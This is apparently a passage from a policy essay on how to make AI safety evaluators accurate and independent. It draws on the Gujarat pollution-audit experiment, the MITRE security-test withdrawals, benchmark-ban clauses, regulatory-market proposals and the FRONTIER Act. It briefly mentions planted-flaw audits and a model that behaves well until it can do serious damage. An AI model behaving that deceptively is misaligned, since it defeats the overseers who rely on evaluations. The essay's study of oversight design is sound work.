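- **Central pay.** Auditors received their fees from a common fund instead of the factory. In the first year the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
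- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. This suggests that the same firms could do honest work when they had a reason to, and that the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors.

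So a planted-flaw test would measure an AI evaluator's skill, but only checks on its ordinary work would show whether it used that skill when a client was paying. An evaluator could find nearly every flaw in an organiser's models and still go easy on a developer whose next contract it wanted.

### What happened to the pollution

Average pollution from the factories in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because they polluted water less. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system raised the estimate, and limiting the effect of their readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

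Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. In more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power. Factories that exceeded the limit by less than half rarely faced such action, so they had less to fear from an honest auditor.

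More accurate AI evaluations would do little for safety if developers could ignore them. In Gujarat, honest reports went to a regulator willing to punish the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the new system's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300, though both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which changes made the difference

The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much each contributed. Every factory in the new system got all four, and Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test them separately. They argue that the changes depended on one another. With back-checks alone, for example, factories would still have looked for lenient auditors, and with higher pay alone, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

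The accuracy payments began a year after the other changes, so their effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported pollution had been falling in the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments started. This suggests that auditors responded to the money, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks helped too. Auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately even at factories in the old system, perhaps because they thought inspectors might come there too.

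The accuracy payments probably weren't large enough on their own to make auditors work honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously taken no measurements would spend an extra 26,000 rupees to do the job properly, leaving 26,500 from the top fee of 52,500. An auditor who invented the readings and got the lowest fee would keep all 35,000. Honest work therefore paid 8,500 rupees less in the short run, so auditors must have had other reasons to do it. They may have feared losing future work or their licences, and they no longer had to please the factory.

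The scoring formula had a weakness too. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so overstating one pollutant could cancel out understating another. A single average score for AI evaluators could similarly let a false alarm offset a missed flaw.

In both years, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. Duflo and colleagues think the better pay attracted them. AI evaluators might likewise accept regular checks as a condition of well-paid work, even if they would refuse an unpaid public contest.

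### When scoring changes behaviour

The two systems differed in almost everything except that someone checked the auditors' work.

| | PCAOB inspections | The Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company it audits | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor | The company it audits | A common fund |
| What the checks examine | Whether the auditor had enough evidence | The pollution itself |
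| Who learns the results | The public, except for most criticism of quality control | The auditors, while the regulator gets only a summary |
| What a bad result can cost | Penalties in serious cases, and perhaps some clients | Lower pay in the second year, and perhaps future work |

Gujarat's auditors became more honest although nobody published their individual scores. The regulator received only summaries of the auditors' accuracy, without the detail needed to punish particular factories. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking evaluators' work and changing who hires them, but not for ranking them publicly. Neither case shows what would happen if a regulator published scores and also used them to decide who got work, as Senator Franken's amendment would have allowed with credit ratings.

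The American evidence suggests that publication alone has a limited effect. Clients largely ignored long lists of faults but reacted to a simple verdict, and some audit firms then tried to escape the verdict by changing reviewers. If developers still chose their own evaluators, a PCAOB for AI would have to be compulsory and give clear verdicts to have much influence on whom they hired.

Gujarat's system would be hard to copy exactly because any certified auditor there could take the same measurements, whereas AI evaluators specialise and need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to get to know a client. For example, a common fund could pay an AI evaluator for two or three years while other evaluators repeated a random fifth of its tests. Developers would have to keep the tested version of each model available for the repeat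 tests. The first evaluator wouldn't know in advance which tests would be repeated, so it would have a reason to do all of them carefully.

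## Security vendors that withdrew from public tests

The cybersecurity industry has a clearer case of established firms refusing public comparison. In 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, three of the best-known makers of security software, pulled out of a prominent test they had taken for years. They are an imperfect stand-in for AI evaluators because they don't judge other firms' work and instead sell products that others test. But they faced the choice a trusted evaluator would face if someone offered it a credible public test.

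### How MITRE tests security products

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research programmes, many for the government. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and invites security companies to submit products for its ATT&CK Evaluations. Most of these products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches laptops and servers for signs of intrusion.

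Every year MITRE chooses one or more real hacking groups and reconstructs their methods from public reports. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that MITRE's staff then carry out the whole attack on a practice network. MITRE knows every step it took, so it can tell what each product missed, much as the organiser of an auditing game knows which flaw they planted. According to *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), MITRE also grades how much context each alarm gives. The best grade, technique-level detection, means the product identified the exact method the attacker used. A separate test records the step at which the product blocked the attack.

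In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity to its tests and began counting alerts. According to MITRE, some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

The test has two weaknesses. Vendors pay to take part, and they know in advance which hacking group MITRE will imitate. VentureBeat reports that some have used this knowledge to game the results.

### Why MITRE doesn't rank the products

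MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* tells vendors that the evaluations are not a competitive analysis, so they include no scores, rankings or ratings. MITRE publishes what each product did at each step and lets customers decide which product suits them. This is sensible up to a point, since a hospital with two security staff may prefer a product that raises five clear alarms to one that catches slightly more attacks but raises 500.

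Leaving out the ranking also makes the test less risky to join, which may have helped MITRE attract about 30 vendors a year at its peak. But the vendors made their own rankings. Within minutes after one early round, a vendor emailed the research firm Forrester to say it had "dominated". Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) recounts that in 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft claimed 100% coverage by counting detections more generously. Each company reported the most favourable part of the data, as the salesman does in Milgrom's model.

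Customers had trouble checking these claims. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says many security staff struggle to interpret the results, because there is so much data and MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. American companies that ignored long inspection reports on their auditors had a similar problem.

### The three withdrawals

Microsoft announced on 13 June 2025 that it would leave MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that leaving would let the company concentrate on new products and on its Secure Future Initiative. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September with almost the same explanation. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers, and Palo Alto Networks wanted to develop its platform faster. None of the three openly criticised the test, though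 SentinelOne's remark that "Done right, nothing has come close" may have been an implied criticism.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, largely accepted these reasons in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He agreed that the test takes a lot of staff time and that MITRE might have made it too hard that year. He also admitted MITRE had let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse.

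CrowdStrike took part in the test, but Igal Gofman, a director there, was harsher about it. He called it "vendor theater" and said companies were spending huge sums on publicity instead of better security.

Ten companies besides CrowdStrike took part in 2025, including Sophos, Trend Micro, ESET and smaller firms such as Cynet and WithSecure. Participation had been falling before the three left. Techzine counts 30 vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. CrowdStrike had missed the 2024 round, so at most ten of that year's 19 vendors returned. At least six other companies therefore dropped out along with the three, and they attracted far less attention.

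CrowdStrike's absence from the 2024 test shows why a single missed round is weak evidence about a company's motives. A Reddit user who claimed to work there suggested that the test came too soon after that July's worldwide outage involving its software. CrowdStrike returned in 2025 and reported detecting 100% of the attack.

### The 2026 round and a rival test

MITRE promised to restart the vendor forum, and in February 2026 it set up an advisory council for the ATT&CK programme. It isn't yet clear whether any of the three companies came back for the 2026 round. MITRE released the results of the previous two rounds in December. Field Effect (2026), a smaller security firm, did sign up, and said the evaluations were one of the industry's few chances "to separate reality from marketing". This fits the theory that lesser-known firms gain more from a public test.

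Palo Alto Networks joined a new test called PIVOT, run by the British company SE Labs. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, lists CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom as the other participants announced so far. SE Labs' hackers imitate known groups through a complete attack. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence. In *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, SE Labs promises a comparative view of the products, so Palo Alto Networks has moved from a test without rankings to a more openly competitive one.

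Palo Alto Networks had a chance to practice, however, in a private pilot that SE Labs ran before the public round. Cisco and Trend Micro also took part in the pilot, but SE Labs hasn't named them as participants in the public round. It may not have announced them yet. Still, a private pilot lets vendors that expect a bad result withdraw before anyone sees it, but SE Labs reduced this problem by naming companies in the pilot.

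### Whether the leavers lost customers

There is no public evidence that any of the three companies lost business or standing by withdrawing. In October 2026 the research firm IDC named Microsoft a leader in endpoint security (Lefferts, 2026, *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader*). This is only mildly reassuring, because the announcement is Microsoft's own, an analyst's rating doesn't show how many customers left, and Microsoft sells its security software in packages with products that companies already use. Measuring the effect properly would require customer renewal rates for the three companies and for CrowdStrike, before and after the withdrawals.

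It would be unsurprising if few customers had reacted to the withdrawals. Many couldn't interpret the results even when the companies took part, and large customers can try a product on their own networks before buying. Forrester had advised customers not to buy anything based on the MITRE results alone.

### Protecting a lead or rejecting a poor test

The vendors that withdrew may have been protecting their reputations, or they may have decided that the test had become too expensive and too easy to game. Their past results don't show which. Palo Alto Networks reported technique-level detection of every step in its last two rounds. Microsoft reported the same for Linux and macOS in 2024, with no false positives, and SentinelOne (2024) reported 100% detection without delays.

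Vendors' claims of perfect scores need caution. Forrester's Allie Mellen told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only the parts it likes, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a contest. But the companies evidently didn't withdraw because of a series of bad results. A company with a perfect score can only repeat it or do worse, so another test puts its reputation at risk. It also has good reason not to pay for another test if it thinks customers no longer believe perfect scores.

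Some evidence supports the complaint that the test had become a poor one. Techzine reports that in 2024 some vendors chose settings to match MITRE's criteria, such as turning background noise into alerts, which would overwhelm a real security team. In 2025 the average detection rate was almost 100%. Techzine attributes this partly to weaker vendors leaving, but that can't be the whole explanation. By its account, about two-thirds of the 2024 participants detected less than half of the attack, so at most seven of the 19 did better. The three well-known vendors that left were presumably among those seven, which leaves at most four that could have returned. At least seven of the 11 vendors in 2025 were therefore either new or had done badly a year earlier. They may have improved a great deal, or vendors may have become too good at preparing for the test.

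Clancy thought the test was too hard, while Techzine thought the scores were too high. Both could be right if preparing took months of work and nearly everyone who prepared got top marks. A famous vendor would then be paying a lot for a result that didn't distinguish it from Cynet. Microsoft could easily afford what much smaller companies were spending, so cost alone is a poor explanation for its withdrawal. But the smaller companies had more to gain from appearing beside famous names, so the test could be worth the money for them and not for Microsoft.

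The 2025 results were still informative beyond the headline figures. Forrester found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts in each attack, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Three products blocked harmless activity. The companies that withdrew avoided comparison on these measures and on attacks against cloud systems, which MITRE tested for the first time. An incumbent worried about its lead would have had more reason to withdraw that year than in earlier years.

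Other observations would help to separate the two explanations.

| Observation | If they were protecting a lead | If they were rejecting a poor test | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they take other public comparisons | They avoid any that could put a rival ahead | They take tests they consider better | Palo Alto Networks joined PIVOT |
| Whether they return once MITRE fixes the faults | They stay away | They return | Unclear for the 2026 round |
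| How they did in any private trials of the 2025 attacks | Worse than in earlier rounds | About as well as before | They haven't published any |
| Whether they say what would bring them back | They give general reasons | They name the faults | They gave general reasons |

The evidence suggests that Palo Alto Networks withdrew because the test was poor, since it also took part in the 2025 enterprise test by AV-Comparatives (2025). Microsoft's and SentinelOne's reasons are harder to judge. *SE Labs Q4 2025 Endpoint Protection* (2025), a record kept by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), lists both among the vendors in a test published that December. But a laboratory can sometimes test a product without its maker's agreement, so they may not have volunteered. Countersignalling, or withdrawing to show confidence, is also possible because customers had other information and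 high scores were common. However, CrowdStrike was just as prominent and didn't withdraw.

### Licences that forbid published comparisons

Withdrawing from a test works only if the tester needs the company's cooperation. Database companies used licence terms to stop testers who didn't need it. In 1983 David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of the speed of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of DeWitt's department and demanded that DeWitt be fired. Oracle then added a term to its licence that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other software companies copied this term, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

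The companies' concern was reasonable, because a database can run many times slower if the tester sets it up badly. But a ban on all unapproved results also suppresses the careful ones, while the vendor can still publish tests it wins. IBM set a milder term for its own database, letting customers publish results if they disclosed their full method, used up-to-date software and followed IBM's advice on settings.

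A DeWitt clause, a licence term that bans publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission, protects a weak product better than a simple refusal to be tested. If every licence contains the same ban, no company stands out by being silent, so there is no unravelling, in which companies disclose their results one after another to avoid looking weak.

In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its own ban, shortly after announcing a record score on an official benchmark. It was trying to win business from established sellers of data warehouses, so it had a lot to gain from comparison. Its new terms also required any competitor that benchmarked Databricks to let Databricks benchmark it in return.

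Security companies have also used such bans. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It invoked the ban after the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable comparison of firewalls. New York's attorney general sued. In 2003 a court ordered the company to stop using the clause because its wording was deceptive, but didn't outlaw all such clauses.

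### The lawsuits over NSS Labs

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, published tests that compared security products directly. CrowdStrike had paid NSS for private tests and objected to its methods. When NSS included CrowdStrike's product in a public comparison anyway, CrowdStrike sued in February 2017 to stop publication, arguing that NSS had broken their contract and obtained the software improperly. The judge refused to block the results, and NSS published them with a poor rating for CrowdStrike.

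When CrowdStrike and NSS settled in 2019, NSS withdrew the rating and acknowledged that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not properly switched on the product's prevention features. The settlement was negotiated, so it doesn't fully establish who was right. Still, it shows that a company with an obvious interest in suppressing a bad score can also have a valid complaint.

In 2018 NSS brought its own suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, whose members include security vendors and testing laboratories. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow AMTSO's testing standard, and had used their licences to control who could test their products. The defendants denied the allegations, and NSS dropped the case before any court decided whether there was a boycott. NSS closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

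CrowdStrike was a fast-growing challenger in 2017, when it went to court to stop a comparison. By 2025 it was a market leader, and it stayed in MITRE's test while its main rivals left. The result a company expects and how far it trusts the tester may therefore predict its behaviour better than whether it is an incumbent.

### How far this applies to AI evaluators

AI evaluators would be more justified than Microsoft in saying that a test costs too much. A security company can spread the cost over thousands of customers, whereas METR is small and works with only a few developers. But a refusal might embarrass an evaluator more, because evaluators ask developers to accept outside scrutiny.

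Customers might not punish an AI safety evaluator for refusing head-to-head scoring, though. Software buyers can try a product before they buy it. If they still didn't visibly punish vendors for leaving a test, insurers that can't check an evaluator's work seem even less likely to punish an evaluator for refusing.

An organiser might be able to test an evaluator without its consent. NSS obtained CrowdStrike's software through a reseller, and a developer could similarly hire an evaluator for an ordinary job and give it a model with a planted flaw. This would show how carefully the evaluator works when it doesn't know it is being scored. But an evaluator could add a DeWitt clause to its contracts, forbidding clients to publish how well it did. Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders wouldn't know which evaluators had added the clause.

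Withdrawals could end a voluntary contest among AI evaluators much more easily than one among security vendors. MITRE still had 11 products to test after three of the best-known security vendors withdrew. OpenAI has only four embedded assessors, so if three declined to be compared, there would be no one to compare the fourth with.

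## Licensed verifiers that compete for AI developers

Microsoft could leave MITRE's test because customers didn't need a MITRE result to buy its software. AI evaluators would find it harder to refuse head-to-head scoring if developers had to hire a government-licensed evaluator. A bill in Congress would require this of the largest developers, and Connecticut has started a pilot scheme for approving such evaluators. But a licence can show that an evaluator met a minimum standard without showing how it compares with its rivals, and the bill would have officials judge evaluators mainly by their plans.

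### How regulatory markets would work

These schemes are close to an idea called regulatory markets, in which the government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve it, and requires companies to buy oversight from one of them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that would have to buy this oversight, first proposed the idea for AI in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that rules from industry bodies let companies make choices that belong to voters. Private regulators could attract engineers and investors that a government agency can't.

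One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a testing company would have to convince a group of experts that its work justified high confidence that terrorists couldn't get help from the model in making such a weapon. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and keep re-examining the companies they licensed. Hadfield and Clark mention METR and Apollo as evaluators that developers already use. They expect non-profits like these either to raise much more from donors or to become businesses, as Apollo has.

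Developers could choose and switch between licensed regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark write that regulators would not compete on quality, because any that fell short of the government's goals would lose its licence. A licence would therefore show that a regulator had met those goals, but not how far it had exceeded them.

### What a licence test could measure

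A regulator's performance is easiest to measure where accidents are common. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could track crashes among self-driving cars and check whether one regulator's clients had too many. It could review random samples of bank transactions for money laundering that a regulator had missed. For drones with facial recognition, officials could try to break into the software to see whether the regulator's procedures worked. This last method is close to a test with planted flaws, because the officials know which attacks they tried and can see which succeeded.

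There is no useful accident rate for frontier AI catastrophes, so the licence would depend on the experts' judgment unless the experts set their own tests. Hadfield and Clark expect specific measurements to replace some of this judgment over time, but they don't propose publishing each regulator's results or ranking the regulators.

Licences from several countries could give outsiders a rough comparison. In another example, seven regulators use different methods to check facial recognition systems for bias, and three countries each decide which regulators to license. Only three of the seven get a licence in every country. The countries disagree about methods, and the other four regulators may make no more mistakes than those three, though a buyer might assume that the three are the best.

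### What American laws and bills require

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) notes that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

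*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier, a private body that the government has approved to assess developers (the bill calls it an independent verification organization, or IVO). The developer would choose the verifier and presumably pay it, though the bill doesn't specify who pays.

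A new official in the Commerce Department would grant the licences. Applicants would submit a plan describing their tests, how they would get developers to fix problems, and who would do the work. The official would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The bill doesn't require applicants to pass a test of whether they can find flaws the examiner already knows about, although the official might be able to add that requirement when writing the detailed rules.

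A verifier could lose its licence for misleading the government, departing from its plan, losing its independence or using obsolete methods. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to pose an unacceptable catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

This is the part of the bill closest to scoring verifiers on accuracy, but it would rarely catch a poor one. Suppose one assessment in ten involves a serious flaw, and one missed flaw in twenty comes to light. After 20 assessments, a verifier that detects half of all flaws would on average have missed one, and would have about a 95% chance of still having its licence. With one client and a report every six months, the minimum in the bill, 20 assessments would take ten years. Even if a missed flaw came to light, the verifier could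 dispute what it proved, because the bill counts mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Developers would have to publish a summary of each assessment and a redacted copy of the report, including its methods and any limits on the verifier's access. Readers could use these to judge a verifier's reasoning, but not how much it missed. Congress's auditors would report every year on how many verifiers there were, how much work they could take on, how independent they were and what kept new ones out, but wouldn't have to cover accuracy. The Commerce official could order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings, a form of re-performance, but nobody would have to publish how often the two assessments agreed.

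The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. The main risk to a careless verifier would therefore be losing its licence.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes two state versions. The table compares them with the federal bill.

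| | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut's pilot | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Before the House | Law since spring 2026 | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Who approves verifiers | The Commerce Department | The consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | The state attorney general |
| Who chooses and pays the verifier | The developer chooses and would presumably pay | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |
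| What verification does for a developer | Meets a legal duty, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations | Helps it in court but doesn't fully protect it | Would have protected it from some lawsuits |

Fathom, which interviewed evaluation firms about how buyers choose them, backed SB 813 and wrote the model legislation behind this approach. Its argument that the market needs accreditation therefore supports its own proposal. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

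Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315, under which audits begin in 2028, but the federal bill could override it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including outside audits, and Illinois's law is one of its targets. CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan. OpenAI may want serious oversight, but it would also benefit from choosing its own verifier and following one national rule instead of several state ones.

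### Why competition may reward leniency

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that verifiers in these schemes would compete to be lenient. Verifiers need repeat business from the developers they clear, so developers would shop around for lenient ones, as Weil says bond issuers did with credit rating agencies. Legal protection for certified developers worsens the problem by giving them a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

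If five licensed verifiers detected 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of serious flaws, and the government assigned them to developers at random, they would miss 20% of serious flaws on average. If every developer chose the most lenient verifier, that verifier would miss 30%. The public would benefit little from the better verifiers, because they would have no clients. The government could bring the miss rate back down to 20% by requiring a detection rate of at least 80% for a licence, but only if it could measure detection rates.

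Weil thinks the government probably couldn't police verifiers well enough. Supporters of licensing assume that officials understand AI less well than the companies do. To catch a lenient verifier, officials would need the expertise to question its technical judgments and the independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both would need private verifiers much less.

Hadfield and Clark answered part of this objection before Weil made it. They accept that private regulators might help clients cheat, and that the system fails if the government won't revoke licences. But they argue that supervising five or ten regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 AI companies, and that regulators would watch their rivals for cheating. They also blame the rating agencies' failure in 2008 on a lack of government oversight and on the agencies' protection from lawsuits over their mistakes. The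 FRONTIER Act would provide government oversight, but also much of the same protection from lawsuits.

The argument about numbers is weaker for frontier AI, which has few large developers. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI, since each regulator needs several clients. If six developers were split evenly among six verifiers, each verifier would have one client and depend on that client to stay in business.

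But Weil's objection also assumes that judging a verifier takes as much expertise as doing its work. A test with planted flaws takes less, because the examiner already knows the answers. The government would still need specialists to create realistic flaws, but it could hire them for one project instead of having them recheck every assessment.

Bond issuers could hide a rating they disliked, but the FRONTIER Act would stop AI developers from hiding a verifier's report from the government, because the verifier would have to send it to both at the same time. A developer could still replace a strict verifier afterwards, since the bill itself doesn't forbid it.

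If detection rates were published, outsiders could see that a developer had chosen the 70% verifier and trust that verifier's clean report less. But the developer would also know which verifier to hire for an easy assessment. If courts and regulators asked only whether the verifier had a licence, publishing the rates could make shopping for lenient verifiers worse.

### Paying auditors when nobody can tell which are good

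Governments could also try to make careful auditing pay better. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a government that wants to do this but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Careful auditors catch 60% of unsafe companies, while careless ones catch none. A careful auditor earns one unit less than a careless one, because good tools and staff are expensive.

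The companies are racing to develop a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work moves faster, but it risks a disaster, and its auditor slows it down if it gets caught. Each company sees how careful its auditor is before acting. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is careful. Auditors and companies gradually copy their most successful peers.

The obvious policy is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova and colleagues call an adversarial incentive. They propose a vigilant incentive instead, which pays every auditor but takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. With a government payment of 1.2 units, auditors earn the following:

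| How companies behave | Careful auditor, bounty | Careless auditor, bounty | Careful auditor, refundable payment | Careless auditor, refundable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the bounty, careless auditors do better in every row. A careful auditor of unsafe companies collects 60% of 1.2, or 0.72, which doesn't cover its extra cost of 1. A bounty of 2 would cover it, but only until companies noticed and began behaving safely whenever they faced a careful auditor. Careful auditors would then catch nobody and lose the full extra cost, so auditors would become careless again and companies would go back to behaving unsafely. A larger bounty therefore doesn't help, and Bova and colleagues found that almost no auditors stayed careful.

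The refundable payment rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. If companies are safe only when the auditor is careful, a careful auditor keeps the payment and earns 0.2, while a careless one has to give it back. The payment only needs to be slightly more than the extra cost of careful work. Some auditors will still be careless, because once companies are safe whatever the auditor does, careless auditors earn 1.2 and careful ones 0.2. More auditors then become careless until some companies start taking risks again.

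The remedy depends on the government discovering what auditors missed, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only one miss in ten, a careless auditor would usually keep its money, and the payment would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1 to make careful work profitable. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences works like a refundable payment and has the same weakness, although developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which might reveal more misses.

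Bova and colleagues also found that paying auditors helped less when there were about ten AI companies, which is closer to the frontier market, than when there were 50. If the payment is too generous, auditors slow down companies even when the risk is low enough that society would prefer faster progress.

Bova and colleagues also warn that a reputation system can act like a bounty if it gives auditors high ratings for catching unsafe companies. An evaluator whose clients behaved well because they expected a thorough search would have few discoveries to be rated on. A test with planted flaws avoids this problem because the organiser supplies the flaws, however well developers behave. It would also remove the difficulty that the model starts from, because a government that could measure auditors' quality could pay the good ones more.

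### A simulation of evaluators with conflicts of interest

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, of evaluators that take money from the companies they score. It includes six AI developers, their funders, a regulator, the media and the public. One evaluator publishes the developers' benchmark scores. AI models make the main decisions in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others.

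In the version with a conflict of interest, the evaluator can charge for each submission, publish only a developer's best result and sell early access to the test. Rich developers could then buy more attempts, and funders might mistake their higher scores for quality. If a model's score typically varies by five points between attempts, the best of five attempts will be almost six points above its average.

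The simulation doesn't settle whether this happens. Dave and colleagues made only a very small comparison, and the effect on market concentration reversed depending on whether AI models or fixed rules made the decisions. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. It also has only one evaluator, so it can't show whether competition between evaluators would reduce or worsen such capture.

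Their main experiment is more informative for a government that wants to keep its licence test secret. Hiding benchmark questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks but moved them further away on three, where the hidden questions happened to reward skills that developers had already concentrated on. A secret test for evaluators could also give too much credit for the wrong skills.

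### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would replace licensed verifiers with insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety because it would pay for the harm they caused. It could hire METR or any other evaluator to do the testing. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, which it already knows how to do from other industries.

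Fire insurers originally backed Underwriters Laboratories, but manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil argues that this works because the people a toaster might burn are usually the ones who buy it, so buyers demand safe toasters. A cyberattack by an AI model, however, might hurt people who never used it. American car insurers face a similar problem with pedestrians, and they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting them.

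An insurer would have a direct reason to care about detection rates. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and each undetected flaw costs the insurer $100 million on average. The insurer expects to lose $1 million per model with an evaluator that finds 90% of flaws, and $5 million with one that finds 50%. It should be willing to pay up to $4 million more per model for the better evaluator, and a good deal to find out which evaluator is better.

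Insurers might still misjudge the risk, since AI companies have no long record of claims. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had such records, and that they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess. But insurers compete for clients, and one that charged too little could look successful for years if no large claim arrived, much as a careless evaluator can.

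Weil concedes that insurance alone can't deal with the most extreme risks. A one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion. An insurer with $2 billion to lose would go bankrupt long before paying the full $1 trillion, so it would count only $2 million of that expected loss and have no more at stake in such a risk than an auditor paid a fee.

Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and wants public oversight of the risks that insurance can't cover. All frontier developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and courts could impose heavy damages after near misses. Weil adds that precautions against insurable harm, such as secure systems and close monitoring, also make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for break-ins like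 the Hugging Face incident, but less reassuring for a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage, because such a model would cause no small claims for an insurer to learn from.

### Whether an incumbent could stay unscored

In a regulatory market like Hadfield and Clark's, an established evaluator couldn't refuse the government's test and still sell oversight. The government might reveal only that it passed, but the evaluator could lose business even if the test were easy. In the earlier two-evaluator example, the incumbent detects either 90% or 50% of flaws and the entrant either 80% or 40%. If a licence required 45%, buyers would learn nothing new about the incumbent, whose expected rate would still be 70%. But they would know that an entrant that passed detects 80%, so the incumbent would lose half its contracts to a rival that had never been compared with it directly.

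The FRONTIER Act would be more comfortable for incumbents, since an evaluator with a good plan could earn a licence without anyone measuring its detection rate. An evaluator such as METR could also continue its voluntary agreements with developers without a licence. As a subcontractor, it would have the same duties as the licensed verifier, but the verifier would be responsible for the report, and outsiders might struggle to tell which of them had missed a flaw. Some incumbents may worry more about the independence rules. Apollo wants to sell monitoring tools to developers, and Accenture is investing alongside Anthropic, so either might have trouble getting a licence.

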